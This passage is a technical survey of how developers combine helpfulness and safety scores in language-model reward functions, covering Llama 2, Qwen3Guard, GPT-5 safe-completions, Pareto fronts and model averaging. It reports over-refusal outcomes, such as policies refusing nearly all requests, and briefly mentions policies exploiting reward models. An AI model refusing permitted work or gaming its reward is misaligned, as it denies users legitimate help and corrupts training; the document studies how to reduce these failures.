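*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model for images and text whose reward is a weighted sum of four parts, covering attention to the image, helpfulness, format and the specific task. Its developers set the weights to comparable scales so that no part would dominate. This addresses the problem of one reward model's scores varying more than another's, but it doesn't determine how much safety should count.

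Developers can also fit the weights to examples of the behaviour they want. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, did this at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a score built from simple yes-or-no statements about the response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

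$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where each $\phi_i$ is one of these probabilities, or the probability that the response falls into a broader class such as "ideal" or "unacceptable". To fit the weights, the researchers generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response containing the forbidden material. They then minimised a hinge loss, which for each pair is

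$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The weights depend on the helpfulness model's scores, because if it scores a harmful answer far above a better one, the rules need enough weight to reverse that order. With about 20 weights for each type of request, the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type were enough.

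The researchers compared the resulting policy with one trained only for helpfulness and one whose reward model also learned from human safety comparisons. Team members judged responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written each response.

| Safety signal added to helpfulness training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
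| Human comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based score | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based policy was a little less safe than the one trained on human comparisons, but it refused far fewer safe requests. Only 70 of the 353 prompts should have been refused, so all three safety figures look better than they would on harmful requests alone. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the policy trained without a safety signal avoided unsafe content in 69.3% of its responses, compared with 99.8% for the policy trained on human comparisons and 96.0% for the rule-based policy.

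The human comparisons also contained too few examples of bad refusals at first, so in an early run the policy trained on them refused every safe request in the test set. The researchers corrected the data, but its coverage may still explain part of the final gap.

Mu and colleagues' method also suggests a way to rank the partial answer first in the three-response example, which no weighted sum of helpfulness and safety alone can do: add a third score. With helpfulness and safety weighted equally, adding 0.1 for safe, limited help would raise the partial answer's total to 0.60, above the refusal's. Developers would have to know in advance that they wanted such answers and write a rule to identify them.

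### Llama 2's piecewise reward

For the Llama 2 chat models, Meta avoided weights altogether. It tagged the training prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, and used the rule

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On tagged prompts, the reward is the safety score, so the refusal gets the highest reward, 1.0. On untagged prompts, the reward is the helpfulness score unless the safety score is below 0.15, in which case the reward is the safety score. The full answer's safety score is 0.1, so its reward is 0.1, and the partial answer gets the highest reward, 0.5.

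Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 to filter unsafe responses. On its safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe (precision of 0.89), and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe responses (recall of 0.55). On an untagged prompt, the other 45% of unsafe responses would get past the filter, and training would reward them only for being helpful.

The filter's precision would probably be much lower on ordinary, untagged prompts than on the risky prompts used to measure it. About 44% of the responses in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 imply that the filter wrongly caught about 5% of safe responses. If it made errors at the same rates on everyday requests, where perhaps 1% of responses are unsafe, fewer than one in ten of the responses it caught would be unsafe. The real precision may be higher, since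 a safe reply about grammar is less likely to be mistaken for an unsafe one than a safe reply about weapons.

Meta then applied two transformations to the chosen score. The logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, converts a score between 0 and 1 back to the unbounded scale on which Bradley–Terry models learn. Near the ends of the 0-to-1 scale, large differences look small. A step from 0.98 to 0.99 is worth 0.70 on the logit scale, while one from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth 0.04. (The refusal's score of 1.0 is a simplification, because its logit would be infinite.) Whitening then shifts and rescales the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

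The reward jumps sharply at the threshold. If the full answer's safety score were 0.16 instead of 0.10, its reward on an untagged prompt would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and it would easily beat the partial answer. PPO can train on a reward with jumps, but a small error in the safety score can determine whether training encourages or discourages a response. Above the threshold, making a reply safer does not increase its reward.

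Because of this jump, a lower safety score can even raise the reward. A useless reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets a reward of 0.05 if its safety score is 0.16, but 0.14 if its safety score drops to 0.14. Such replies are probably rare in a model that already follows instructions, so this may not have mattered much in practice.

The tags matter more because the reward for a tagged prompt depends only on the safety score. An excellent safe answer earns no more than a curt refusal with the same score, so when someone tags a harmless question by mistake, the policy learns to refuse it. The finished model never sees the tags, so it has to infer from a request's wording whether only safety counted for similar requests in training.

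Several later systems rely on tags even more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which assigned each general prompt to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset and took the reward from the corresponding reward model. There is no threshold, so in the example the refusal would score higher on a safety prompt and the full answer would score higher on a helpfulness prompt. DeepSeek used these learned rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training could lead the policy to exploit the reward models.

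*Self-ReSET* (2026), which trains models to recover when their reasoning becomes unsafe, reduces the reward to 1 or 0. On a prompt labelled harmful, any safe response earns 1. On a benign prompt, a response earns 1 only if it is safe and not a refusal. This removes the incentive to refuse benign requests, but the reward doesn't distinguish a good answer from a poor one, and it depends on the prompt being labelled correctly.

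Alibaba's Qwen team made the rule depend on the response instead. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a classifier checks each response and its reasoning for unsafe content and detects refusals, while a separate model scores helpfulness. An unsafe response receives the lower of its helpfulness score and −10, and a refusal receives the lower of its helpfulness score and −5. Every other response receives its helpfulness score. Taking the lower number ensures that being unsafe never raises a response's reward, which could happen under Meta's rule.

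The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this reward and, for comparison, with one that gave safe responses 1 and all others 0. They used only harmful prompts for training, then tested the results on 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. The table gives the results with the model's reasoning mode turned off. Two models judged safety, and the last column shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness.

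| Training reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B judge) | Safe (WildGuard judge) | Refused | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Combined | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With only safety in the reward, the policy learned to refuse almost everything. The combined reward prevented this and still made the model much safer. The size of the improvement depends on the judge, since one found unsafe content in 13.5% of responses and the other in 1.9%. The penalty for refusing also applied to plainly malicious requests, so the policy had to answer them safely without refusing. This may be too difficult for some prompts, which could explain some of the remaining unsafe content.

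### Multiplying the scores

The product $R = h \cdot s$ is high only if both scores are reasonably high. In the example, the partial answer earns 0.25, the refusal 0.10 and the full answer 0.09. Raising the lower score also increases the reward more than raising the higher score by the same amount. Raising the full answer's safety by 0.1 would add 0.09 to its reward, while raising its helpfulness by 0.1 would add only 0.01. For the refusal, raising helpfulness would add more.

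*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends multiplication for a related reason. When developers add up rewards for correctness, format and other qualities, a policy can get rewarded for the other qualities while getting the answer wrong. Multiplying by correctness removes that reward unless the answer is right. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses multiplication this way for format.

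Multiplying the scores only makes sense if neither can be negative. Two ordinary Bradley–Terry scores of −2 and −3 would multiply to +6, so a response that was bad in both respects would get a high reward. Each score's zero point also needs a clear meaning, because a zero on either score makes the whole reward zero. If all the sampled responses to a prompt have a safety score of zero, they all get zero reward, and the prompt provides no training signal for GRPO.

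*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) adds a constant to each score before multiplying, so that a single zero does not make the reward zero. The constant for safety is the average safety of the policy's responses to the prompt, and the constant for helpfulness is one half. Treating the example's scores as the probabilities in the paper's formula gives 0.92 for the refusal, 1.03 for the partial answer and 0.89 for the full answer. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink relative to the rewards.

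Zhang, Torr and colleagues want a safe but unhelpful response to rank above any harmful one, and a harmful but useless response above a harmful and detailed one. Multiplying the two scores doesn't guarantee this ranking, because it gives the more helpful of two equally harmful responses the higher reward. They use the reward to derive labels for pairs of responses rather than training with it directly, and an extra shift in those labels lets them treat pairs of harmful responses differently.

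### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI used the product of the two scores to train GPT-5, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the most detailed public account of such a reward in a large assistant. OpenAI wanted to replace training that taught models to judge whether a prompt was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. Under that training, a model's response depends heavily on how the prompt is worded. In one example, a user asks for the electrical figures needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered in full when the request read like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

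Safe-completion training starts with demonstrations. A model reads OpenAI's content policy, reasons about it, and chooses between answering directly, giving only general guidance that stays within the policy, and declining while suggesting something constructive. The policy model learns to imitate the reasoning and the answer without having the content policy in front of it. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

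$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i, \qquad h_i, s_i \in [0,1]$$

The safety score $s_i$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with the content policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with intermediate values for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h_i$ can be high because the response does what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or because it serves the user's wider interests (indirect helpfulness), for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives.

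A refusal that offers indirect help can receive a higher reward than a partial answer. In the running example, the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and receives a reward of 0.10. If it also suggested asking a mutual acquaintance to pass on a message, its helpfulness score might rise to 0.4 and its reward to 0.40, above that of the partial answer. Whether multiplying the two scores favours partial compliance therefore depends on how the helpfulness model scores indirect help.

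#### The controlled comparison

The researchers trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. One received refusal training and the other safe-completion training, but they had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those two differ in many other ways.

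The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, two-thirds of them about unlawful activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders marked each response as safe or unsafe under the content policy and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scored 1, safety advice 2, a partial answer or useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4. Another grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use, which means they could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

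| Intent | Safety: safe-completion compared with refusal training | Helpfulness of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point |

The method improved results on dual-use prompts, which it was designed to do because intent is hardest to judge in those requests. However, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about unlawful activity. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though the newer model's other improvements may explain much of that.

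On malicious prompts, a model can go from 1 to 3 on the grader's helpfulness scale by adding safe alternatives to its bare refusals, without giving a malicious user anything they asked for. Safe-completion training directly rewards that change, so the large gain in helpfulness on these prompts shows that the training worked as intended. But most people wouldn't say the model had become much more useful for those requests.

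The researchers also averaged helpfulness over safe responses only, so the two models' averages cover different sets of responses. Suppose a refusal-trained model gives 80 safe answers with an average rating of 3, and 20 unsafe ones. Its helpfulness is 3.0, because the unsafe answers don't count. If another model gave the same 80 answers but replaced the 20 unsafe ones with safety advice rated 2, its average would be 2.8, even though the only change was that it became safer. A model's average can also rise if its less helpful responses become unsafe and are excluded. This effect probably doesn't explain a gain of more than a point, but it could matter for the small gains on benign and dual-use prompts.

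A human evaluation partly addresses this, because reviewers compared the helpfulness of both responses whether or not they were safe. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about unlawful activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30%, and the rest were ties. They also chose the safe-completion model more often when asked which response struck the better balance.

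#### Severity of the remaining failures

Because $s_i$ can take intermediate values, the training rewards the policy for making a violation milder even if it doesn't avoid one. The researchers had a grader rate the harmfulness of the unsafe responses as negligible, low, moderate or high. With safe-completion training, fewer of them were rated moderate or high, whatever the user's intent. Human reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of the safe-completion model's responses.

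In the controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, safety was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to these prompts, 14.7% were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The experiment is good evidence that the whole training method works better than the refusal training it replaced, but much weaker evidence for multiplying the two scores. The safe-completion model was also trained on different demonstrations and rewarded for indirect helpfulness. The researchers did not train another model on the weighted sum of the same two scores, which might have produced some of the same benefits.

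### Making addition behave like "and"

Developers can keep the sum and change the scores that go into it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, begin by asking what the combined reward should mean. Their answer is that it should reflect the probability that a response is good in every respect. They call a response good on a property if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response, and transform each Bradley–Terry score accordingly:

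$$u_i(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's score on property $i$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that the response beats the reference on that property. Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers inside them, so if the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the sum of the $u_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference on every property.

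The paper's example compares two responses. The first beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and the second with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Adding the raw scores gives 4.39 for each response, because the second's excellent score exactly makes up for its mediocre one. The probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the transformed sum would favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, while training on the raw sum would favour neither.

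If the scores in the running example are read as such probabilities, the transformed sum is the logarithm of the product. Both rank the partial answer first, but the logarithm still clearly separates bad responses from terrible ones when their products are all close to zero. If the full answer's safety fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the product would drop only from 0.09 to 0.0009, while its logarithm would drop from −2.4 to −7.0.

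The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. Again with a coefficient of 1, going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw score, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed score. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the larger increase under the raw score would mostly reinforce the model's errors.

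The independence assumption is doubtful for requests like the one for an email address. A judge who thinks the user's reasons are innocent is more likely to call an informative reply both helpful and harmless. If the two judgements are positively correlated, the formula underestimates the chance that a response is good on both. The partial answer's chance would then be above 25%, so it would still rank first here, but the formula could rank responses wrongly when their scores are closer.

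Developers still choose a trade-off when they pick the reference score for each property. If the reference for one property is low, the model exceeds it easily, so the reward for that property soon levels off and training concentrates on the other.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the method with PPO on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the baseline, they tried nine weighted sums and reported the best. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. It also did better when they skipped training and picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses, so the gain doesn't depend on PPO.

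The definition of a win favours the new method, because it depends on whether a response is good on both properties, which is what the transformed sum aims for. Someone willing to accept a small loss of helpfulness for a large gain in harmlessness would count wins differently. But the method also reduced a known problem. When the researchers trained only for harmlessness on raw scores, the policy increasingly told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, much as Bai and colleagues saw in 2022. Transforming the score made this considerably rarer.

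### How much the formula matters

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, compared seven ways of combining scores, and the choice made no measurable difference. He trained separate preference models for 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with GPT-3.5 Turbo supplying the comparisons. He then combined their scores for PPO using:

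- a weighted sum
- the lowest score
- a softened version of the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores
- a lower quantile, set at one third
- the median
- the geometric mean, which is the product followed by a root

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policies from all seven versions to a policy trained with a single preference model, and the differences among the seven were indistinguishable from noise. Human workers also clearly preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with the weighted sum to the same model trained with a single preference model. The advantage shrank as models grew, which fits earlier evidence that larger reward models handle mixed data better. Williams suggests that the benefit may be even smaller for the most capable models.

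Williams's results suggest that the formula matters little on average, but they don't show that it makes no difference to a dangerous request. The formula does change the ranking in the three-response example, where the lowest score and the geometric mean put the partial answer first and the equal-weight sum puts the refusal first, but that example was chosen so that the two scores conflict as much as possible. Many of Williams's principles overlap, and a response that is relevant, factual and easy to understand will do well under any of the seven formulas, as will a careful correction of a user's grammar. He also compared the formulas using only his smallest model and measured overall preference, which could hide differences on the few prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict.

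Separate scores can also reveal unwanted tendencies in human preference data. When the weights were fitted to the human choices in HH-RLHF, sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, meaning that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic response. A developer who noticed this could set that weight to zero without collecting new data. A single preference model would have learned the same tendency without making it visible.

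Some recent developers have gone back to using a single judge for both helpfulness and safety. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a language model to reason about responses before scoring them, and included safety examples in the same training data as general preferences. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single judge that takes context into account and scores responses to harmless, borderline and harmful prompts. Neither approach needs a formula for combining helpfulness and safety, because the judge's score already reflects both. Beam's training still showed a trade-off between the two. During reinforcement learning, the model that specialised in safety refused 8.3% more harmful requests than before, in relative terms, and complied with 10.5% fewer harmless ones. A later training stage largely restored compliance with harmless requests, but reversed about half of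 the gain in refusing harmful ones.

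## What changing the weights can and cannot achieve

In the three-response example, no weighted sum of helpfulness and safety ranks the partial answer first, because an even mix of refusals and full answers has the same average helpfulness (0.5) and higher average safety (0.55 against 0.5). If the goal is good average scores, developers can in principle reach all the best trade-offs with weighted sums, because every point on the Pareto front maximises one of these sums.

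### Why weighted sums cover the Pareto front

Suppose that A and B are two policies. A third policy, C, could toss a loaded coin for each request, answering as A would with probability $\lambda$ and as B would otherwise. If $H$ and $S$ are a policy's average helpfulness and safety scores, then

$$H_C = \lambda H_A + (1-\lambda) H_B, \qquad S_C = \lambda S_A + (1-\lambda) S_B$$

Varying $\lambda$ traces the straight line from A to B on a graph of $H$ against $S$. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex.

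A convex set has no dents, so a straight line can touch it at any point on its outer edge without cutting through it. All points on the line have the same value of $wH + (1-w)S$, for some $w$ that depends on the line's slope, and no achievable pair of averages has a higher value. Each point on the Pareto front is therefore optimal for the weighted sum with some $w$ between 0 and 1.

The argument also holds for tasks with many steps, where each action affects later ones. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that if policies may randomise, developers need only find the best policies for weighted sums and can build the rest of the front by mixing them. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies is enough to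 optimise any function of $K$ long-run averages, not only weighted sums, as long as the function always improves when one of the averages does.

Several policies can maximise the same weighted sum. In the three-response example, the refusal has the highest sum when $w$ is below about 0.53, and the full answer does when $w$ is above it. Mixtures of the two are optimal only at the crossover, where all of these policies tie, so the weighted sum can't determine which to choose.

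The KL penalty removes these ties. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, put a weighted reward into the earlier formula for the best penalised policy. With a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, it becomes

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,h(x,y) + (1-w)\,s(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_w(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes the three responses equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. The formula then gives these results:

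| Weight on helpfulness, $w$ | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 18% | 8% | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 26% | 57% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Changing the weight now moves the policy smoothly from refusing to answering in full. But no choice of $w$ or $\beta$ raises the partial answer's share above its initial one-third.

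### Choosing the weight beforehand

The theory guarantees that a suitable weight exists but doesn't show how to find it. In the table, raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 changes almost nothing, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 covers more than half the range of helpfulness. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce policies that mostly cluster near the extremes. *SURF* (2026) analyses this uneven spacing and adjusts the weights so that repeated training runs produce policies spread evenly along the front.

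*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual practice, in which engineers set the weights, train, look at the behaviour and try again. It calls this practice "semi-blind" because the engineers see only the few trade-offs they tried. The practice also leaves the engineers to decide how much each objective matters, a decision that may not be theirs to make.

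Roijers and colleagues add that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between real alternatives. A committee could probably compare three finished assistants and say which one refuses too much. It would struggle to say how many points of safety one point of helpfulness is worth. This is the main practical reason to train for a range of trade-offs, even when developers will release only one model. (Training with a limit on average harm avoids choosing a weight, because the algorithm adjusts it during training, but someone still has to choose the limit.)

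*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists further objections to weighted sums: they are sensitive to the scale of each reward, the reward models may be calibrated differently, and the objectives can interfere with each other during training. These problems make a given weight harder to interpret or train with, but the right weight may still exist.

### What training can find

The convexity argument covers every possible policy, including many that no training run would produce. For example, if the policy almost never samples a careful partial answer, training can't reinforce that answer, however high its reward.

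The argument also relies on the coin toss. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example in which a policy must always pick the same option, and weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal policies. The same happens in the three-response example if the assistant must give one fixed reply. The partial answer is then Pareto-optimal, because neither of the other replies beats it on both scores, but no weight selects it.

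This matters less for an assistant that handles millions of requests. Without randomizing, it could refuse half of a large group of similar requests and answer the rest in full, which would give nearly the same averages as a random mix. So the trade-offs that weighted sums can't reach usually matter only to someone who objects to mixing refusals with full answers.

### Averages and individual responses

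There is good reason to object, because half of the even mix is full answers with a safety score of 0.1, and refusing other users doesn't make those answers any safer.

The literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguishes two ways of judging a policy. Both use a utility function $u$, a rule that turns a pair of scores into one number for how good the outcome is. One applies $u$ to the averages, and the other applies it to each outcome and then averages the results:

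$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[h],\, \mathbb{E}[s]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[u(h, s)\big]$$

Hayes and colleagues call these the scalarised expected returns and the expected scalarised returns. For a weighted sum they are always equal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For other functions they can rank policies in opposite orders, as the product of the two scores shows:

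| Policy | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix of refusal and full answer | 0.275 | 0.095 |
| Always the partial answer | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Roijers and colleagues give a similar example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Tossing a coin to choose between the first two gives average rewards of (1.5, 1.5). If the two rewards are multiplied after averaging, the coin toss beats always receiving (1, 1). If they are multiplied for each outcome before averaging, the coin toss scores zero, because one of the two rewards is always zero.

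The right version depends on whether good outcomes make up for bad ones. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer doesn't mind an occasional late arrival, so only the average journey matters. If the employer fined every late arrival, each journey would have to be good enough. In a medical example from Roijers and colleagues, a policy could give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient neither. Its averages might look excellent even though both patients were badly treated. An assistant's users are more like the patients, since each receives only their own response.

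Averaging would still make sense if a safety score measured expected harm exactly. Two equally harmful responses would then do as much damage as one harmless response and one twice as harmful, and the even mix would be slightly safer than the partial answer. Hayes and colleagues note that weighted sums suit objectives with market prices, where each extra unit is worth the same. Reward model scores are not guaranteed to have this property, because the models learn which response people prefer, not how much harm it would do. The drop in safety score from 0.5 to 0.1 may represent far more harm than the drop from 1.0 to 0.5.

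To rank the partial answer first, developers therefore need a nonlinear function of each response's scores, such as their product or the sum of their logarithms. Such a function still gives each response a single number, so PPO or GRPO can train on it as usual. Keeping the two scores separate lets developers choose that function, which they can't do once a single reward model has merged the objectives.

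Nonlinear utility functions cause more trouble when rewards arrive over several steps. Suppose a conversation's utility is its total helpfulness or its total safety, whichever is lower. The next reply can score either 4 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, written (4, 4), or (0, 5). If earlier replies earned (3, 3), then (4, 4) is better because it gives a utility of 7 instead of 3. If they earned (5, 0), then (0, 5) is better because it gives 5 instead of 4. Roijers and colleagues use these numbers to show that the best action can depend on past rewards, which standard algorithms ignore. Single-response RLHF avoids this problem because it scores the whole response once, but training on long conversations with a score for each turn would face it.

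### One training run per weighting

The simplest way to produce a range of trade-offs is a weight sweep, in which developers train a separate policy for each weighting. With steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Each finished model takes no more compute to use than any other model of the same size, but adding a new weighting requires another training run.

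Zhou and colleagues measured 13.8 GPU hours for one such run on a safety task, or about 83 for the six weightings they tried. Researchers use the fronts from these sweeps as the standard for judging methods that need less compute.

Developers may not need so many runs. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) covers the possible weightings with a small portfolio of policies. A fixed policy's weighted score changes linearly with the weights, so a policy trained for one weighting is usually close to the best for similar weightings. In the table above, for instance, the policies for 0.0 and 0.2 are almost the same.

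Other methods reduce the number of runs or make each one cheaper. This is what each needs to offer 11 balances between two objectives:

| Method | Policies trained | Extra cost when generating text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight sweep | 11, with reinforcement learning | None |
| Multi-objective direct preference optimisation | 11, without reinforcement learning | None |
| Averaging specialised models | 2 | A new average for each change of balance |
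| One policy that reads the desired balance | 1 | None |
| Guidance during generation | None, but 2 special reward models | Both reward models run for every token |

### Averaging specialised models

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one policy for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then take a weighted average of the policies' parameters (the networks' internal weights). If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the policies trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, the combined model has parameters $\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$. Developers can change $\lambda$ afterwards without more training.

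Averaging the parameters differs from choosing between the two models at random, and for an arbitrary pair of networks it would probably produce nonsense. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses: that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the corresponding average of the specialists' scores, which is what random choice would achieve on average, and that varying $\lambda$ traces the Pareto front. They expect both to hold approximately when the specialists stay close to their shared starting point.

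Their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model mostly supported this. On two summarisation tasks, they measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower was better. Averaging did worse than a weight sweep on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). They also tested a helpful assistant, but all its reward models measured whether the answer was adequate, so the objectives conflicted much less than helpfulness and harmlessness do.

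When the objectives do conflict, averaging has done worse than other methods. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gave a front that dominated the one from averaging. Zhou and colleagues also found that averaging did worse than their method when the averaged specialists were trained without reinforcement learning. Both comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method, but Gupta and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that each specialist does badly on the reward it wasn't trained for.

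Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show the problem with a model that has just two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and these rewards:

$$r_1 = -(a-1)^2 - (b-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(a-3)^2 - 4(b+1)^2$$

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), where the equally weighted reward is −3.5. The best possible point is (2, −0.6), with a reward of −2.6. Averaging misses this point because $r_2$ is four times as sensitive to $b$ as $r_1$ is, so the best value of $b$ is much closer to the second specialist's. Choosing $\lambda$ by trial instead of setting it to one half would raise the reward to about −2.86, but no point on the line between the specialists reaches −2.6.

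To address this, Xie and colleagues train each model on a mixture of rewards that gives more weight to one objective. In the example, they use weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for one model and the reverse for the other. Averaging these two models gives about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum. The number of training runs stays the same, but the models start closer together, so averaging them gives a narrower range of balances between the objectives.

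*Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) lets the mixture change with the prompt, because safe and risky prompts have different fronts and a single $\lambda$ can't be best for both. A small trained network takes the model's internal state as input and sets the mixture separately at each layer. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a varied population of these networks, and the user's preferences decide which one to use. In one test, on summarisation, setting the mixture equal to the user's weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable utility.

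Kong and colleagues also argue that weighted sums miss non-convex regions of the Pareto front of merged models, which their evolutionary search can reach. This is true for a restricted family of models, but choosing at random between two models on either side of such a region would give better average scores than using a model inside it. Reaching the region is useful mainly to someone who wants every response to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Even then, the search would have to score individual responses, because a model can have good average scores without balancing the two in each response.

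### Training directly on comparisons

Multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), by Zhou and colleagues, still trains a separate model for each weighting, but each one takes less compute. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons of responses without sampling new responses or running reinforcement learning.

DPO uses the formula for the best penalised policy in reverse. Rearranging the formula for two objectives gives

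$$w\,h(x,y) + (1-w)\,s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z_w(x)$$

The policy's own probabilities therefore determine the weighted reward, apart from the last term. That term is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Suppose developers have helpfulness comparisons and a trained safety model. Solving for $h$ and putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

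$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{1-w}{w}\big(s(x,y^+) - s(x,y^-)\big)\right)\right]$$

The last part, which contains the safety scores, is the margin term. When $w = 1$, this term is zero, leaving ordinary DPO on the helpfulness data.

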